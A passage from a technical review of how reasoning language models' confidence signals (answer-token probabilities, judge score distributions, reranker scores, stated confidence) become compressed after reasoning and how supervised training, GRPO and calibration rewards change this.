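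The average token probability also changed, from 0.149 after the bare question to 0.732 after the original prompt, so a threshold chosen under one prompt would be useless under the other. Most of the change in AUROC came from adding an instruction to give only a short answer, which removed the advantage of stated confidence and put the token probability very slightly ahead. Moving "Answer:" from the user's message to the model's reply made little difference.

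Kim and Kang didn't test reasoning, and the instruction might matter less when the trace already states the answer. In *PiCSAR*, five versions of the prompt for the answer term gave accuracies between 54.0% and 54.6% for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500. That suggests little sensitivity to the prompt, but both figures are for the full score, which the trace term dominates. The effect of the prompt also depends on answer format. When Kim and Kang's models chose an option letter instead of writing the answer out, changing the prompt moved the AUROC comparison by only 0.043 on average and never reversed it. One-word answers like those on POPE may be similarly robust.

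When a model uses an answer's probability to decide whether to give that answer, Kim and Kang recommend computing the probability under the prompt that produced the answer. They also recommend reporting the full prompt, how token probabilities were combined, and a measure of ranking alongside ECE. Without these details, two papers can reach opposite conclusions about answer confidence because they measured it differently.

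### When answer tokens have kept some signal

Answer-token probabilities seem most useful when the trace doesn't settle the answer, either because the question is hard or because a limit stops the reasoning early. They may also be more useful for comparing responses to one question than for comparing different questions. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested this distinction by separately scoring the reasoning, the response that follows it and the final answer, using gaps between logits instead of probabilities.

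For four of its five models, including gpt-oss-20b and two Qwen models, the answer tokens separated right from wrong responses to the same question better than the reasoning or the response after it did. The reasoning or the response after it was more often best at ranking questions by how accurately the model answers them. This fits the answer term's success in choosing between responses on GPQA-Diamond. But the signal was weak even where it was strongest, with an overall AUROC of 0.633 for answer tokens. The same test might have found an even weaker signal with probabilities, which can round to one.

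A remaining signal can also point in the wrong direction. Althoubi found a negative weight for the answer's log-probability, when used alongside five other confidence signals, in all four reasoning models tested, including Qwen3-8B with reasoning on. The weights lay between −0.10 and −0.38, while three of the four models without reasoning had a positive weight. This doesn't contradict the results on GPQA-Diamond, because a signal that helps on its own can receive a negative weight alongside others that overlap with it. But anyone who wants to use the answer's probability should first check whether higher values go with right answers, using labelled answers from the same model, prompt and kind of question.

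## Judge models whose scores narrow after reasoning

When a model's answer is a score, the probabilities of the possible scores can be part of the answer, whereas on a multiple-choice question the answer token's probability is at most a warning that the answer may be wrong. A text that gets 4 out of 5 with some probability on 5 is probably better than one that gets 4 with some probability on 3. If reasoning pushes the probability of 4 close to one for both texts, that difference is lost and the comparison gets worse.

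### Two ways to read a score

Developers often use a language model as a *judge*, which rates or compares texts in place of human raters. A pointwise judge scores one text at a time, a pairwise judge picks the better of two, and a listwise judge orders several. The simplest way to read a score is to take the most probable one. The alternative is to average all possible scores, weighting each by its probability:

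$$\bar{s} = \sum_s s\,P(s).$$

The table applies both methods to two invented texts on a five-point scale.

| Text | P(3) | P(4) | P(5) | Most probable score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, no reasoning | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4 | 4.3 |
| Y, no reasoning | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.8 |
| X, after reasoning | 0 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 4 | 4.001 |
| Y, after reasoning | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0 | 4 | 3.999 |

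Without reasoning, X and Y have the same most probable score, but X's mean is clearly higher. After reasoning, the means are 4.001 for X and 3.999 for Y, which are equal for most purposes. X is still ahead before rounding, but only because its last 0.001 of probability happens to be on 5. If the leftover probabilities were swapped, Y would rank higher.

*TrustJudge* (2025) formalizes this point. Taking the most probable score can give different distributions the same number, while the mean preserves more of the difference. The mean also loses information, since a judge that splits its probability evenly between 3 and 5 has the same mean as one that is certain of 4. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps each judge's whole distribution and combines several judges' distributions before computing a score. It beat the best single local judge in 12 of 16 test settings. The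 paper also reports that scores computed from the distribution usually outperformed the single decoded score.

If a yes/no judge's "yes" counts as 1 and its "no" as 0, the mean is the probability of "yes". Gulati and Wunder compute this probability by adding up the probabilities of all tokens that express "yes" and dividing by the total for "yes" and "no" tokens. They leave the sampled verdict out of their main results because it creates many ties.

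### Scoring with and without reasoning

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mean of a judge's score distribution with its most probable score across several judge models and benchmarks. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. Reasoning before scoring narrowed the distribution, and when they used the mean, judging without reasoning was more accurate in 30 of 40 cases.

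The 30 cases concern pointwise judges, which score each text separately. Reasoning mostly helped pairwise judges, which rank two texts against each other, probably because they can compare the texts as they reason. With a pointwise judge, the comparison depends on small differences between two scores.

With reasoning, two texts less often had the same most probable score. But when they did tie, switching to the mean recovered less accuracy than it did without reasoning. This would be expected if reasoning leads the model to settle on one score and leave little probability on the others.

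The cases share models and test items, so 30 out of 40 is weaker evidence than 30 independent wins would be. Wang and colleagues also used one prompt per setting. Reasoning might have done better if they had sampled several traces for each text and averaged the scores.

### Judging the relevance of search results

Researchers did try this for search engines. A *reranker* is a judge that estimates how relevant each retrieved passage is to a query, so that the most relevant passages can go first. In *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking* (2025), Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues trained rerankers to output "true" or "false" and ranked passages by the probability of "true". One group learned to answer immediately and another learned to reason first, from the same roughly 386,000 examples. The models were Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the training reasoning came from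 DeepSeek-R1.

They also tested the reasoning rerankers with reasoning disabled, by filling in a trace that contained only a statement that the thinking was finished. Finally, they sampled eight traces per passage and averaged the eight probabilities.

The table gives the results for the 7B model. NDCG@10 measures the quality of the first ten results by adding up credit for each passage's relevance, with less credit for passages further down the list, and dividing the total by the best possible total. MS MARCO consists of web search queries, while BRIGHT's queries take more reasoning to match with a passage. The share of middle scores comes from one of the MS MARCO test sets.

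| Reranker | NDCG@10, MS MARCO | NDCG@10, BRIGHT | Scores between 0.1 and 0.9 | Score in the finger example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer immediately | 62.4 | 31.0 | 11.4% | 0.374 |
| Trained to reason | 57.4 | 27.8 | almost none | 0.999 |
| Trained to reason, reasoning disabled | 58.8 | 30.8 | 21.4% | 0.810 |
| Trained to reason, average of eight | 59.2 | 30.7 | 20% | 0.877 |

In the finger example, the query asks how to help a jammed finger. The passage mainly explains how a jammed finger differs from a broken one and mentions in passing that a splint can treat both. In its trace, the model described the passage as "somewhat relevant", wrote that it left out icing and elevation, and then concluded that the answer was true. The probability of "true" was 0.999, which reflected that conclusion but not the sensible assessment of partial relevance before it.

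Reasoning made the 7B model better at deciding whether a passage was relevant but worse at ranking passages. With a cut-off of 0.5, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was higher with reasoning than with reasoning disabled on four of the five MS MARCO test sets. A reranker can get more yes/no decisions right and still produce a worse list, because the list depends on the order of the passages that count as relevant.

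The missing middle scores, to which Jedidi and colleagues attribute the worse ranking, are probably not the whole explanation, since most middle scores belong to passages outside the top ten. Each query had 100 passages. The reasoning model scored 29.0% of them above 0.9, or about 29 per query, compared with about 20 for the model that answered immediately. With so many passages above 0.9, the top ten often depends on score differences within that range, which the published distributions are too coarse to show.

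Smaller models benefited more from reasoning. Disabling it lowered the 1.5B model's score on BRIGHT from 15.6 to 11.6 but slightly improved the ranking on MS MARCO at every model size.

### Larger rerankers and further training

The 2025 experiments stopped at 7 billion parameters. *Beyond Polarization* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to seven Qwen models with up to 32 billion. After fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, direct scoring ranked better than reasoning in 20 of 21 combinations of model and benchmark. For Qwen3-32B on DL19, one of the MS MARCO test sets, NDCG@10 was 73.7 without reasoning and 70.1 with it. Direct scoring was better in all 21 combinations when the reasoning came from Gemini 3 Pro, although human annotators preferred Gemini's reasoning to DeepSeek-R1's in 70% of the cases they checked.

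Without fine-tuning, the results were more mixed. Reasoning raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on BRIGHT from 11.1 to 15.3 but lowered Qwen3-32B's score on DL19 from 67.7 to 58.5.

In one attempt to fix the reasoning rerankers, Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded the correct true/false label. The retrained rerankers classified passages at least as accurately as direct scoring in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark, but direct scoring still ranked passages better in all nine.

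Reinforcement learning reduced the average gap across the nine combinations from 6.2 points to 2.0, though Chen and colleagues stress that a gap remained. For Qwen3-14B, the remaining gap was only 0.3 points on DL19 and 0.6 on BRIGHT. When they trained the direct-scoring version of that model with three random seeds, its results had a standard deviation of 1.7 points on DL19 and 0.7 on BRIGHT. The remaining gap could therefore be due to chance in those two cases, but it is harder to attribute to chance across all nine.

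Another attempt used a finer scale, as Jedidi and colleagues had suggested. The models gave both a true/false label and a score from 0 to 4, and the researchers averaged the probability of "true" with the mean score, rescaled to between 0 and 1. This improved reranking with and without reasoning, but scoring without reasoning still did better by 2.0 to 11.3 points on DL19 and DL20, a similar test set. After reasoning, a model can put nearly all its probability on "3", just as it can on "true", so a finer scale doesn't by itself restore the spread in scores.

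### Scores before and after the same reasoning

Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to give its label twice, once before reasoning and once after. The two labels were identical, so any difference in rankings had to come from their probabilities.

| Label used for ranking | DL19 | DL20 | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reasoning | 72.7 | 69.2 | 22.0 |
| After the reasoning | 68.2 | 66.0 | 19.5 |

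The paper concludes that the reasoning between the two labels weakens the ranking signal. This is plausible, but the first label is already in the text when the model produces the second. The model could copy it with a probability near one, much as Welch and colleagues' model repeated its earlier answers over several rounds. Replacing the reasoning with neutral text would show how much of the loss comes from copying.

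Chen and colleagues explain the loss as a bottleneck. Before reasoning, the model's activations can represent relevance on a continuous scale. Passing that assessment through a written trace loses fine distinctions because the trace consists of discrete words. A true/false decision survives because it depends only on which side of a threshold a passage falls on, whereas a ranking also depends on the distance from the threshold.

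The query and the passage are still in the context when the model produces the final label, so the model can draw on them as well as on the trace. The bottleneck account holds only if the model relies mostly on the trace at that point. The trace-swapping experiments suggest that models often do.

### Averaging several reasoned judgements

Averaging the reasoning reranker's scores over eight traces estimates the probability of "true" across traces. This improved the reranker by 1.8 points on MS MARCO and 2.9 on BRIGHT, which closed about a third of the gap to direct scoring on MS MARCO and nine tenths of it on BRIGHT.

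Each trace gives a score close to 0 or 1, so an average between 0.1 and 0.9 means the eight traces disagreed. About a fifth of passages got such an average, and a single trace would not have shown the disagreement. In the finger example, the average of 0.877 is roughly what seven traces answering "true" and one answering "false" would produce.

But the share of traces that end in "true" doesn't measure how relevant a passage is. If every trace describes a passage as somewhat relevant and rounds this up to "true", the average stays near one no matter how many traces are sampled. This may be why the average in the finger example was much higher than the 0.374 from the model trained to answer immediately. Averaging also requires eight full traces per passage, while direct scoring needs only one label and still ranked slightly better on both benchmarks.

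Pairwise judges can use repeated judgements too. In *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) found that single verdicts from reasoning judges were noisy. Their method combines several verdicts, which may include ties, by fitting a calibrated model to the pattern of votes. A majority vote would treat a five-to-four split the same as a unanimous verdict, even though the close vote may mean that the texts are about equally good.

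A different approach trains the mean predicted score directly. *TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) combined ordinary training on written reasoning with a loss on this mean, and outperformed existing methods on four judging datasets. *REAL* (2026) uses a similar objective in reinforcement learning, rewarding traces that lead to accurate scores while also training the score prediction itself.

Such a loss improves the average without necessarily widening the distribution. If the human score is 4, a judge that puts 0.999 on 4 and a judge that splits its probability evenly between 3 and 5 both have almost no loss. Better scores from a judge trained this way are therefore not evidence that its probabilities have become less compressed.

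## How supervised and reinforcement training change the answer token's probability

Training can target the answer token's probability directly, as in the methods that put a judge's mean score into the loss, or reward only the final answer. Yaldiz and colleagues compared one method of each kind. They trained three Qwen3 models on 500 CommonsenseQA questions and, separately, on 500 OpenAI Moderation messages, then measured accuracy and ECE.

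### Supervised training on the answer label

In supervised training, the model receives a question $x$ and learns to produce the correct letter $c$. The loss is the negative log-probability of that letter:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln p(c \mid x).$$

The loss is 0.001 when the model gives the correct letter a probability of 0.999, and 0.69 when that probability is 0.5. A confident mistake produces a much larger loss, 6.9 if the model puts 0.999 on a wrong letter and 0.001 on the correct one.

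Suppose the model meets many two-option questions that it can't tell apart, and the option it prefers is right on 70% of them. If it gives that option probability $p$, its average loss is $-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$. This is 2.07 at $p = 0.999$ and reaches its minimum, 0.61, at $p = 0.7$. Minimising the loss therefore moves $p$ towards the model's accuracy. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* similarly argues that, in pre-training, a model that is 70% confident on questions where it is 60% accurate could reduce its loss by lowering that confidence, and that training should find the improvement if it is easy to learn.

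### Reinforcement learning on the whole response

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lets the model write a complete response, then checks the final answer. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Yaldiz and colleagues used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each response's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of other responses to the same question:

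$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

The result, $A_i$, is the response's *advantage*. Training makes every token in a response more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. If 24 of 32 responses are right, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. The answer letter gets the same advantage as every other token in its response.

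The reward doesn't depend on confidence. A wrong answer earns 0 whether its probability was 0.51 or 0.999. Suppose that a certain kind of trace reaches the right one of two options 70% of the time, and that the model then gives the trace's option probability $p$. The expected reward is

$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p,$$

which keeps rising until $p$ reaches 1. The supervised loss is lowest at 0.7, but here any doubt at the answer token costs reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes the same limitation of RLVR as an incentive to guess when uncertain. Yaldiz and colleagues expect that RLVR would push even a well-calibrated answer token towards one, though they didn't test this.

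GRPO lowers the probability of a wrong answer token, but its effect weakens as that probability rises. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, derives the size of the gradient on a token's logits as $2|w|(1-p)$, where $w$ is the advantage multiplied by a correction for how far the model has changed since it generated the response. At $p = 0.999$, the gradient is 500 times smaller than at $p = 0.5$. The supervised loss has a gradient of size $2(1-p_c)$, where $p_c$ is the probability of the *correct* letter, so a confident mistake gets nearly the largest correction possible. GRPO barely corrects the same mistake at the answer token, so any substantial correction has to come from changes to the reasoning trace.

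### Accuracy rose and confidence stayed near one

The table gives accuracy and ECE for Qwen3-1.7B, in percentage points, along with their sum. The last row is a method described below.

| Training | CommonsenseQA: accuracy | ECE | Sum | Moderation: accuracy | ECE | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 29.9 | 97.4 | 82.2 | 16.2 | 98.4 |
| Supervised | 68.6 | 7.4 | 75.9 | 83.7 | 3.5 | 87.3 |
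| GRPO | 73.7 | 24.4 | 98.1 | 87.8 | 12.2 | 100.0 |
| GRPO with answer-token loss | 73.7 | 16.0 | 89.7 | 88.6 | 8.7 | 97.2 |

The sum of accuracy and ECE equals the model's mean confidence if confidence is at least as high as accuracy in every group of answers used to calculate ECE. If the model is underconfident in some group, the sum is only an upper limit on mean confidence. It is reasonable to assume that the untrained and GRPO models are not underconfident in any group, because nearly all their answers have probabilities close to one. On that assumption, mean confidence on CommonsenseQA was about 97% before GRPO and 98% after it. ECE fell by 5.5 points because accuracy rose by 6.2 points while confidence hardly changed. Supervised training lowered mean confidence to 76% at most.

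Yaldiz and colleagues also tested the models on two datasets not used in training, which gives 12 combinations of model and dataset. The sum rose after GRPO in 11 of them, but never by more than 2.2 points. On the moderation messages it reached 100.0 for Qwen3-1.7B, so practically every answer, right or wrong, had a probability of one.

The supervised models benefit from answering without reasoning as well as from their loss. Their CommonsenseQA prompt contains an empty reasoning block, while the untrained and GRPO models write a trace first. Some of the drop in ECE from 29.9 to 7.4 might therefore have occurred without training if the original model had answered immediately. Fu and colleagues saw such a difference in models whose weights they hadn't changed. Testing the untrained Qwen3 models with the empty reasoning block would separate the effect of training from the effect of skipping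 the trace, but the paper doesn't include that condition.

The researchers also chose each method's best checkpoint using the test set. This probably inflates all the trained models' results slightly and makes small differences between them hard to interpret, but it can't explain a gap as large as the one between 7.4 and 24.4.

### A loss on the answer token

To keep GRPO's accuracy but reduce its overconfidence, Yaldiz and colleagues trained the trace and the answer token differently. GRPO still trains the trace, but the answer token's advantage is set to zero and a cross-entropy loss, with a weight of 0.001, takes its place. The target depends on the outcome:

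- If the answer is right, the target puts all the probability on that letter (a *one-hot* target).
- If the answer is wrong, the target gives every option the same probability (a *uniform* target).

Pushing a wrong letter's probability to zero would make a different letter the most probable one. The answer would then contradict the trace, and GRPO would reward or punish reasoning that had led to a different answer. With $K$ options, the uniform target lowers the wrong letter's probability only to $1/K$.

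On CommonsenseQA, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy stayed at 73.7% while its ECE fell from 24.4 to 16.0. Compared with plain GRPO, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 79.2% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 83.8% to 82.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

Even a model that met these targets perfectly would be overconfident. If traces of a certain kind are right with frequency $q$, the average target for the letter they reach is

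$$q + \frac{1-q}{K}.$$

For $q = 0.7$, the target is 0.76 with five options and 0.85 with two. On average, the target exceeds $q$ by the error rate divided by $K$. For Qwen3-1.7B, this is 5.3 points on CommonsenseQA and 5.7 on the moderation messages. This part of the error is easy to remove by solving the formula for $q$. But it accounts for only a third of the remaining ECE on CommonsenseQA, so the model is also well short of its targets there.

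Rescaling confidence after training can lower ECE as much as the new loss does. Yaldiz and colleagues rescaled with isotonic regression, which uses labelled answers to fit a non-decreasing function from confidence to accuracy. On the moderation messages, this lowered plain GRPO's ECE from 12.2 to 4.8. The new loss gave an ECE of 8.7 without rescaling and 3.4 with it. But the paper reports no AUROC or other measure of ranking, so we can't tell from it whether the new loss makes the answer token's probability better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

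The new loss also changes what the probability means. After plain GRPO, it mostly measures how clearly the trace points to a letter. Under the new loss, two traces that point to B equally clearly have different targets if B is right in one case and wrong in the other. To meet both targets, the model has to base the probability on the trace's conclusion and also on signs of a likely mistake, such as a skipped step or a kind of question it often gets wrong. This should be possible to some extent, since Xi and colleagues used probes to find information about accuracy in the activations just before the answer.

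Repeating the swap experiment on the retrained models would show whether the answer token's probability now reflects how well the trace supports the answer. If it does, the probability should be much lower when a question about milk is paired with a trace about libraries. Yaldiz and colleagues don't report this test.

When one token both states the answer and expresses the model's confidence, sampling it at random can produce a letter that contradicts the reasoning. If the reasoning leads to B and the model gives B a probability of 0.76, it will write a different letter 24% of the time. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 during training, so a correct trace could end in a wrong letter and receive no reward, and GRPO would then make that good reasoning less likely. Always choosing the most probable letter avoids this problem.

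### Stating confidence before and after reasoning

CALIBER, the method of Finlay and colleagues, leaves the answer token alone and rewards the two probabilities that the model states, one before the trace and one after the answer. With $s$ for the share of sampled responses that are right and $c$ for the response's own correctness (1 or 0), the two numbers earn

$$1 - (p_{\text{before}} - s)^2 \quad\text{and}\quad 1 - (p_{\text{after}} - c)^2.$$

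The model also earns a point for a right answer and another for following the format. Unlike a reward based only on correctness, this reward is lower when the model states high confidence in a wrong answer. After a wrong answer, stating 0.99 earns 0.02 points and stating 0.30 earns 0.91. On average, the squared error is lowest when the stated number equals the true probability that the answer is right.

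The first number was difficult to train alongside the other rewards. All 32 responses to a question share the same target $s$, so if the model states similar numbers in all of them, their rewards are similar too. GRPO trains the model on differences between rewards, and the rewards for the answer and the second number vary much more, so the first number collapsed to a few values early in training. Finlay and colleagues solved this with a warm-up that trained only the first number and the format. It lasted 400 of the 500 steps for a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 steps for a 30-billion-parameter one.

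The next table gives results on BigMathDigits, a set of math problems with numerical answers. ECE and AUROC are computed from the number the model states after its answer.

| Training | 7B: ECE | 7B: AUROC | 7B: accuracy | 30B: ECE | 30B: AUROC | 30B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.208 | 0.644 | 76.1% | 0.137 | 0.609 | 75.1% |
| Right/wrong reward | 0.211 | 0.502 | 78.9% | 0.162 | 0.528 | 83.3% |
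| Reward for the second number only | 0.092 | 0.753 | 78.6% | 0.029 | 0.807 | 82.6% |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.806 | 78.0% | 0.022 | 0.797 | 81.7% |

A plain right/wrong reward made stated confidence almost useless for finding mistakes, while CALIBER made it informative but slightly lowered accuracy. At 30 billion parameters, rewarding only the second number worked about as well. Another method, in which the model outputs its confidence only before reasoning, had an ECE of 0.023 in the 30B model but an AUROC of 0.508. The model probably gave nearly the same number for every question, like score B in the ten-answer table.

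The number stated before reasoning worked much less well in the 30B model. On GPQA, it averaged 0.89 for both right and wrong responses, although only 58% were right. The two targets still seem to matter, because swapping them raised the second number's ECE on all three datasets outside the training domain, at both model sizes.

Rewarding calibration doesn't always make a model's stated confidence informative. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that stated confidence was already concentrated on a few high values before reinforcement learning. Because the model rarely stated other values, training had few alternatives to reinforce and mostly shifted probability between the common ones. This improved average calibration without helping the model distinguish right responses from wrong ones. Yaldiz and colleagues found a similar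 problem at the answer token, where almost no sampled response had a moderate probability.

The training algorithm also affects calibration. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to state the probability that disrupting a gene would have a strong effect on a cell, and rewarded it with the log-probability of the observed result. ECE was 0.292 with standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and 0.036 without that division. Suppose the true chance is 70% and most of the model's stated probabilities are higher. These predictions earn similar rewards when the effect occurs but very different ones when it doesn't, because the log reward penalizes overconfidence heavily. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the small differences and shrinks the large ones, so overconfident predictions lose less than they should. Finlay and colleagues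 left this division out.

### Penalising early commitment

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, tried to change when the model settles on its answer. During GRPO training, they cut each trace at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length and forced ten answers at each cut. If $c_k$ is the share of correct answers at cut $k$, the penalty is

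$$P = \eta \sum_k w_k c_k, \qquad w = (0.5,\ 0.3,\ 0.1,\ -0.1,\ -0.3,\ -0.5),$$

where $\eta$ sets its strength. They subtract $P$ from the advantage of every token in the response, so a negative penalty is a bonus.

With $\eta = 1$, a trace whose forced answers are correct from the start has a penalty of 0. A trace whose share of correct answers rises steadily from 0 to 1 gets a bonus of 0.7, and one whose share jumps from 0 to 1 halfway through gets 0.9. The formula gives the largest bonus to a sudden jump in the middle, the pattern that Scalena and colleagues found in ordinary reasoning traces, although Gai and colleagues describe their aim as gradual growth in confidence.

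The objective also doesn't discourage near-one probabilities at the end of the trace. The last cut has the largest negative weight, so the bonus is greatest when all ten forced answers after the full trace are correct. A model could satisfy this objective perfectly while giving every final answer a probability of 0.999.

On a hard version of Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, the method raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy to 61.1%, from 19.1% with plain GRPO. Part of the gain came from giving partial credit to wrong responses that contained a correct intermediate answer. When Gai and colleagues applied the bonus or penalty only to correct responses, the gain was 24 points instead of 42. A monitoring model found a reasoning flaw in 45.5% of traces, down from 93.5%. On science questions, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 77.5%. These results are good reasons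 to discourage early commitment, but the study didn't measure whether the final answer's probability became more informative.

### Whether RLVR creates the compression

Yaldiz and colleagues argue that GRPO inherits overconfidence, because their models' answers already had near-one probabilities before training. Studies of individual tokens support this. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that RLVR mainly changed the entropy of tokens that were already uncertain and left low-entropy tokens nearly unchanged. In *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, replacing about 10% of a base model's tokens with the RLVR model's choices was enough to match the RLVR model's accuracy. RLVR would therefore be unlikely to change an answer token whose probability is already close to one. But *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that RLVR also changed some predictions the base model had been confident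 in.

However, the Qwen3 models had already undergone reinforcement learning when Yaldiz and colleagues began. The Qwen Pilot Team names RLVR as a key driver of Qwen3's reasoning ability, so the developer's own training could have created the compression before the later GRPO training started. The comparison shows that more GRPO doesn't remove the compression, but it can't show where the compression came from.

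Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, provide the clearest evidence that RLVR raises confidence. They trained Qwen3-8B using GRPO with its reasoning mode off, and its mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Averaged over five mathematical benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4% and ECE improved from 0.311 to 0.248, but AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.749, meaning that confidence became somewhat worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. They also report a rise in a second calibration measure, which counts only overconfident groups. The published values of this measure exceed ECE, which their definition makes impossible, so mean confidence and AUROC are safer evidence.

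It isn't clear how much of this rise occurred at the answer token. Their formula for confidence multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. For a 500-token solution, a product of 0.88 would require an average probability of about 0.9997 per token, so they may have corrected for length. Either way, the score covers the working as well as the answer, and it could have risen because the model's way of writing solutions became more predictable.

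A model earns the full reward every time if all its responses are correct, whether it always writes the same one or spreads its probability over a hundred different ones. The reward therefore doesn't require the model to repeat one trace, but it doesn't encourage variety either. Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that the reward is highest only when the model puts all its probability on a single correct response, but this conclusion is too strong.

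Compression can also appear in models whose reasoning was not trained with RLVR. Welch and colleagues found that answer probabilities rose when instruction-tuned models were simply prompted to reason. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that reasoning disrupted calibration even in models that were only pre-trained, although it measured confidence across samples rather than at the answer token.

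The evidence therefore suggests that most of the compression comes from writing the conclusion before the answer. RLVR does not reward the model for undoing this compression and probably adds a little, since mean confidence rises slightly after GRPO. RLVR seems to have a larger effect on stated confidence, whose AUROC fell from 0.644 to 0.502 in Finlay and colleagues' 7B model. A more direct test would start with a model that has only been pre-trained, prompt it to reason, and record the probability and AUROC of its answer tokens throughout RLVR training.

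## Confidence read before the final answer or across samples

When a model's answer-token probability is uninformative, one can retrain the model or read its confidence somewhere else. Kumaran makes models answer slightly before the end of their traces to avoid the saturated final token. Other researchers average token probabilities over parts of the trace, count its tokens, or ask the model how sure it is.

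### An answer forced at 95% of the trace

Kumaran's procedure for multiple-choice questions has five steps:

1. The model reasons and answers as usual. Only this answer counts as right or wrong.
2. Kumaran cuts the finished trace at 95% of its length and sends it back to the model with the question, in a separate request.
3. The request asks for the model's current answer as a single option label, and Kumaran records the log-probability of every label.
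4. Temperature scaling, fitted on other questions from the same dataset, turns these into calibrated probabilities.
5. The confidence score is the calibrated probability of the answer from step 1, even if another option leads at the cut.

A late change of answer therefore lowers the score. If a model gives B a probability of 0.7 and A 0.2 at the cut, but finally answers A, the score is 0.2. At the final answer token, A's probability would probably be close to one.

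Two of the reasoning models in the study, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B, returned the log-probabilities that this procedure needs. The table compares how well the score and the confidence the models stated in words separated right from wrong answers. Kumaran used a four-option version of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. SuperGPQA-hard is a set of 500 difficult questions from many academic fields, most with ten options.

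| Model | Questions | Trace cut at | AUROC: option probability | AUROC: stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | SimpleQA | 95% | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | MMLU-Pro | 95% | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | SuperGPQA-hard | 100% | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-235B | SimpleQA | 95% | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-235B | MMLU-Pro | 95% | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-235B | SuperGPQA-hard | 100% | 0.56 | 0.64 |

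The method works moderately well for Gemini on the two easier datasets but is little better than chance for Qwen3-235B. With reasoning off, the same Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.73 on SimpleQA and 0.71 on MMLU-Pro, measured at the answer token. Reasoning may account for some of this difference by changing which questions the model gets wrong. Still, reading confidence earlier by 5% of the trace did not bring Qwen's AUROC close to its level without reasoning.

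A likely reason is that many traces have already stated their answer by the 95% mark. In Scalena and colleagues' truncation experiments, confidence typically jumped long before that point. If Qwen3-235B behaves similarly, a cut at 95% leaves the answer in the text, where the model can copy it.

SuperGPQA-hard had the opposite problem. The models often hadn't settled on an option by the 95% mark, where Gemini's option probabilities had an AUROC of only about 0.52. The AUROC was 0.58 at the end of the trace, so Kumaran used that position for this dataset. Kumaran reports that Gemini's saturation, the mean of its highest option probability, rose from about 9% to 71% between the two positions. The 9% can't be a mean over normalised option probabilities, because the highest of at most ten probabilities that sum to one is at least 10%. It may leave out probability that went to other tokens. The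 rise still fits the late changes of answer that Ballon and colleagues found on GPQA Diamond.

The best place to cut the reasoning and force an answer is after the model has narrowed down the options but before it has written its conclusion. That point differs between models and datasets, and in some traces it may not exist, because the answer's probability jumps from near zero to near one within a sentence. Using a forced answer as a confidence score would therefore require choosing the cut on labelled questions similar to the target questions.

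Free-text answers need a different score because they have no list of options. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, Kumaran calibrated a log-probability computed from Gemini's generated answer. This score had an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.62 for stated confidence.

### Scoring the trace with its own token probabilities

A model also computes probabilities for every token of its trace, so one can score the trace without forcing an answer. DeepConf, the method that Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, introduced, defines the confidence at token *i* as

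$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j),$$

where $P_i(j)$ is the probability of the *j*-th most probable token and *k* is the number of candidates counted.

Despite the minus sign, higher values mean more confidence. With $k = 4$, four tokens at 0.25 each give a score of 1.39. If one token has a probability of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the score is 3.46. If the top token has 0.997 and the others have 0.001 each, it is 5.18. The score depends mostly on how improbable the alternatives are, so it keeps rising when the top probability is already close to one. This makes the bunching of probabilities near one less of a problem for this score than for the probability itself.

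DeepConf then combines the token scores in one of several ways:

- **Average confidence** is the mean over the whole trace.
- **Lowest group confidence** is the lowest mean in any sliding window, typically of 2,048 tokens.
- **Bottom-10% confidence** is the mean of the lowest tenth of the window averages.
- **Tail confidence** is the mean over a fixed number of tokens at the end, such as 2,048.

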